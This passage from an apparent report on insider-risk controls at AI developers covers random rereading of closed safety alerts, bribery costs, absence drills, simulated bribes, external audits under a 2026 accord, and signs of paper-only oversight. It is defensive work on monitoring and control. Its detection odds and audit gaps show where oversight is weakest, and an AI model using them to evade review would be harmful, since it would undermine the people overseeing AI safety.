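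To find that kind of lie, somebody has to reread real cases. The second reader should not know the first reader's answer, or even that the case has a first answer, so the software should mix old cases into the ordinary queue. It should choose them at random after they close. If a reviewer has wrongly closed n cases and the company rereads a share s of all closed cases, the chance that it rereads at least one of the n is:

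1 − (1 − s)^n

With ten wrong closures and 10% rereading, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. At 20% it is about 89%.

| Cases wrongly closed | 10% reread | 20% reread | 50% reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 99.9% |

These are the chances that the second reader will open a wrongly closed case, but the reader may not notice the mistake. If the reader notices four in five such mistakes, the chance of catching a reviewer who has wrongly closed ten cases falls to about 57% when 10% of closed cases are reread and 83% when 20% are.

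The top row matters most, since an attacker may need only one favour. Rereading a random 10% of cases would miss that favour nine times out of ten. The developer should therefore reread every closed case in the most dangerous categories and a random sample of the rest. At the earlier workload of 50 transcripts a week, rereading 10% takes 75 minutes and rereading all of them takes 12.5 hours.

Rereading also makes bribery more expensive. The well-paid employee in the earlier example would lose $1 million if caught. If the chance of being caught for a single case is 10%, the smallest tempting bribe is $100,000. If the company rereads every serious case and the second reader catches 80% of wrong closures, the smallest tempting bribe rises to $800,000. To get the same effect through pay, the company would have to multiply the employee's salary by eight.

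An absence drill tests whether the map lists the right people. The company sends someone on leave without access to their accounts and watches what happens. If work stops, that person can cause a false block by falling ill. If an unqualified deputy signs instead, the map is missing a name. If nothing changes, the role may have been a formality. US bank regulators have long recommended that staff take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year, partly because many frauds need the perpetrator's constant attention. An AI developer could easily do the same for anyone who decides alone, and have the stand-in reread a few recent cases.

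Simulated bribes and threats test whether staff would report real ones. Ditz and colleagues recommend fake phishing campaigns and role-play, and a company could also have a stranger offer a reviewer $5,000 for "advice" about a flagged account. Staff should agree to the programme beforehand, without knowing the dates. The company's lawyers should approve each script, and nobody should lose pay or a job over the result. Threats should be simulated only in role-plays that everyone knows about, because a realistic surprise threat against somebody's family would be cruel and might bring in the police.

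The most useful results are the share of people who report the approach and the time before somebody acts on the report. That share can replace the guess, in the earlier calculation for two approvers, that half of those approached would report it. It will probably be too high, because refusing a stranger in an exercise is easier than refusing a real criminal who knows about your debts. The programme also gives employees a good reason to report real offers, since they may suspect that an offer is a test.

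Finally, the company should redraw the map whenever a decisive person leaves, a team changes managers, a vendor takes over work or a new model arrives. This needn't take long, because an analyst can ask the same two questions about each person and compare the answers with those from the previous map. OpenAI's changes of safety leadership in 2026 would have required at least two new maps within a few months.

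### What outsiders and auditors can check

An outsider can check whether a developer has published its rules, whether those rules identify who decides, and whether promised reports appear. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers covered by the California act must publish a safety framework and a report before offering a new frontier model to others. Assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An outsider can therefore learn who is supposed to approve a release but not who closed a particular alert.

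For this kind of reading, Carlucci and colleagues suggest marking each requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown" and treating every unknown as a request for disclosure. The company can answer some of these requests in a sentence, for example by stating how many people must agree. Others require figures over time on how long an alert waits before anyone intervenes, how much agent-written code each reviewer faces, and how old the exceptions to permission rules are. Carlucci and colleagues found that current AI regulation does not generally require such figures. The names of decisive people, rereading results and duress arrangements should stay confidential, so only somebody with inside access can test them.

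Outside auditors may soon have that access. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all the others. The accord creates no legal duty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committee may well meet before its auditor has any findings.

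The accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her description of the gap matches the published commitments.

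A sole auditor could become a new chokepoint if others check less carefully because they rely on the audit. Under the accord, the auditor assesses controls and has no vote on releases. If the internal team keeps checking as carefully as before and the board committee also reads that team's reports, a mistaken audit leaves the company no worse off than having no audit. But a committee that reads only the audit firm's opinion depends on whoever wrote it, who may be a single lead auditor whose next contract depends on the developer. If several developers hire the same firm, one compromised or mistaken method could affect them all.

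Two lead auditors from different firms could each write a conclusion before comparing notes, or a second firm could redo a fifth of the work. Either option costs more and gives more people access to the list of chokepoints. At the very least, the committee should choose and pay the firm, the auditor should report directly to the committee, and the company should publish the scope of the audit.

The auditor, not the company, should pick the decisions to examine. If a tenth of closed alerts never received a second reading that the rules required, an auditor who draws 30 closed alerts at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of these failures. The auditor should then interview the people whose accounts appear in the log, without their managers present, and ask who else could have changed the outcome.

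### Signs of a map that exists only on paper

Several signs suggest that a map shows only how people are supposed to work:

- The map has job titles, but nobody can say who held each role last Tuesday night.
- Its date is earlier than the latest reorganisation or the latest model.
- Approvals continue under the account of somebody who is on holiday.
- Second readers have agreed with every first reading for months, often within seconds of opening the file.
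- Temporary exceptions have no end date, and the list only grows.
- The amount of agent-written code has doubled since the company set its review rules, but the number of reviewers hasn't changed.
- Staff don't know who receives a duress signal, or nobody has ever tested one.
- The team that drew the map also ran all the tests of it.
- The last three maps list the same chokepoints, with no owner or deadline for removing them.

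Some of these have innocent explanations. Two good reviewers may agree for months on easy cases, and a small company may have nobody else to run the tests. The analyst can quickly find out more by asking the person on the night shift to draw their part of the process without looking at the official version. Where the drawing and the official version differ, the analyst should check the logs, and should expect the drawing to be right more often.
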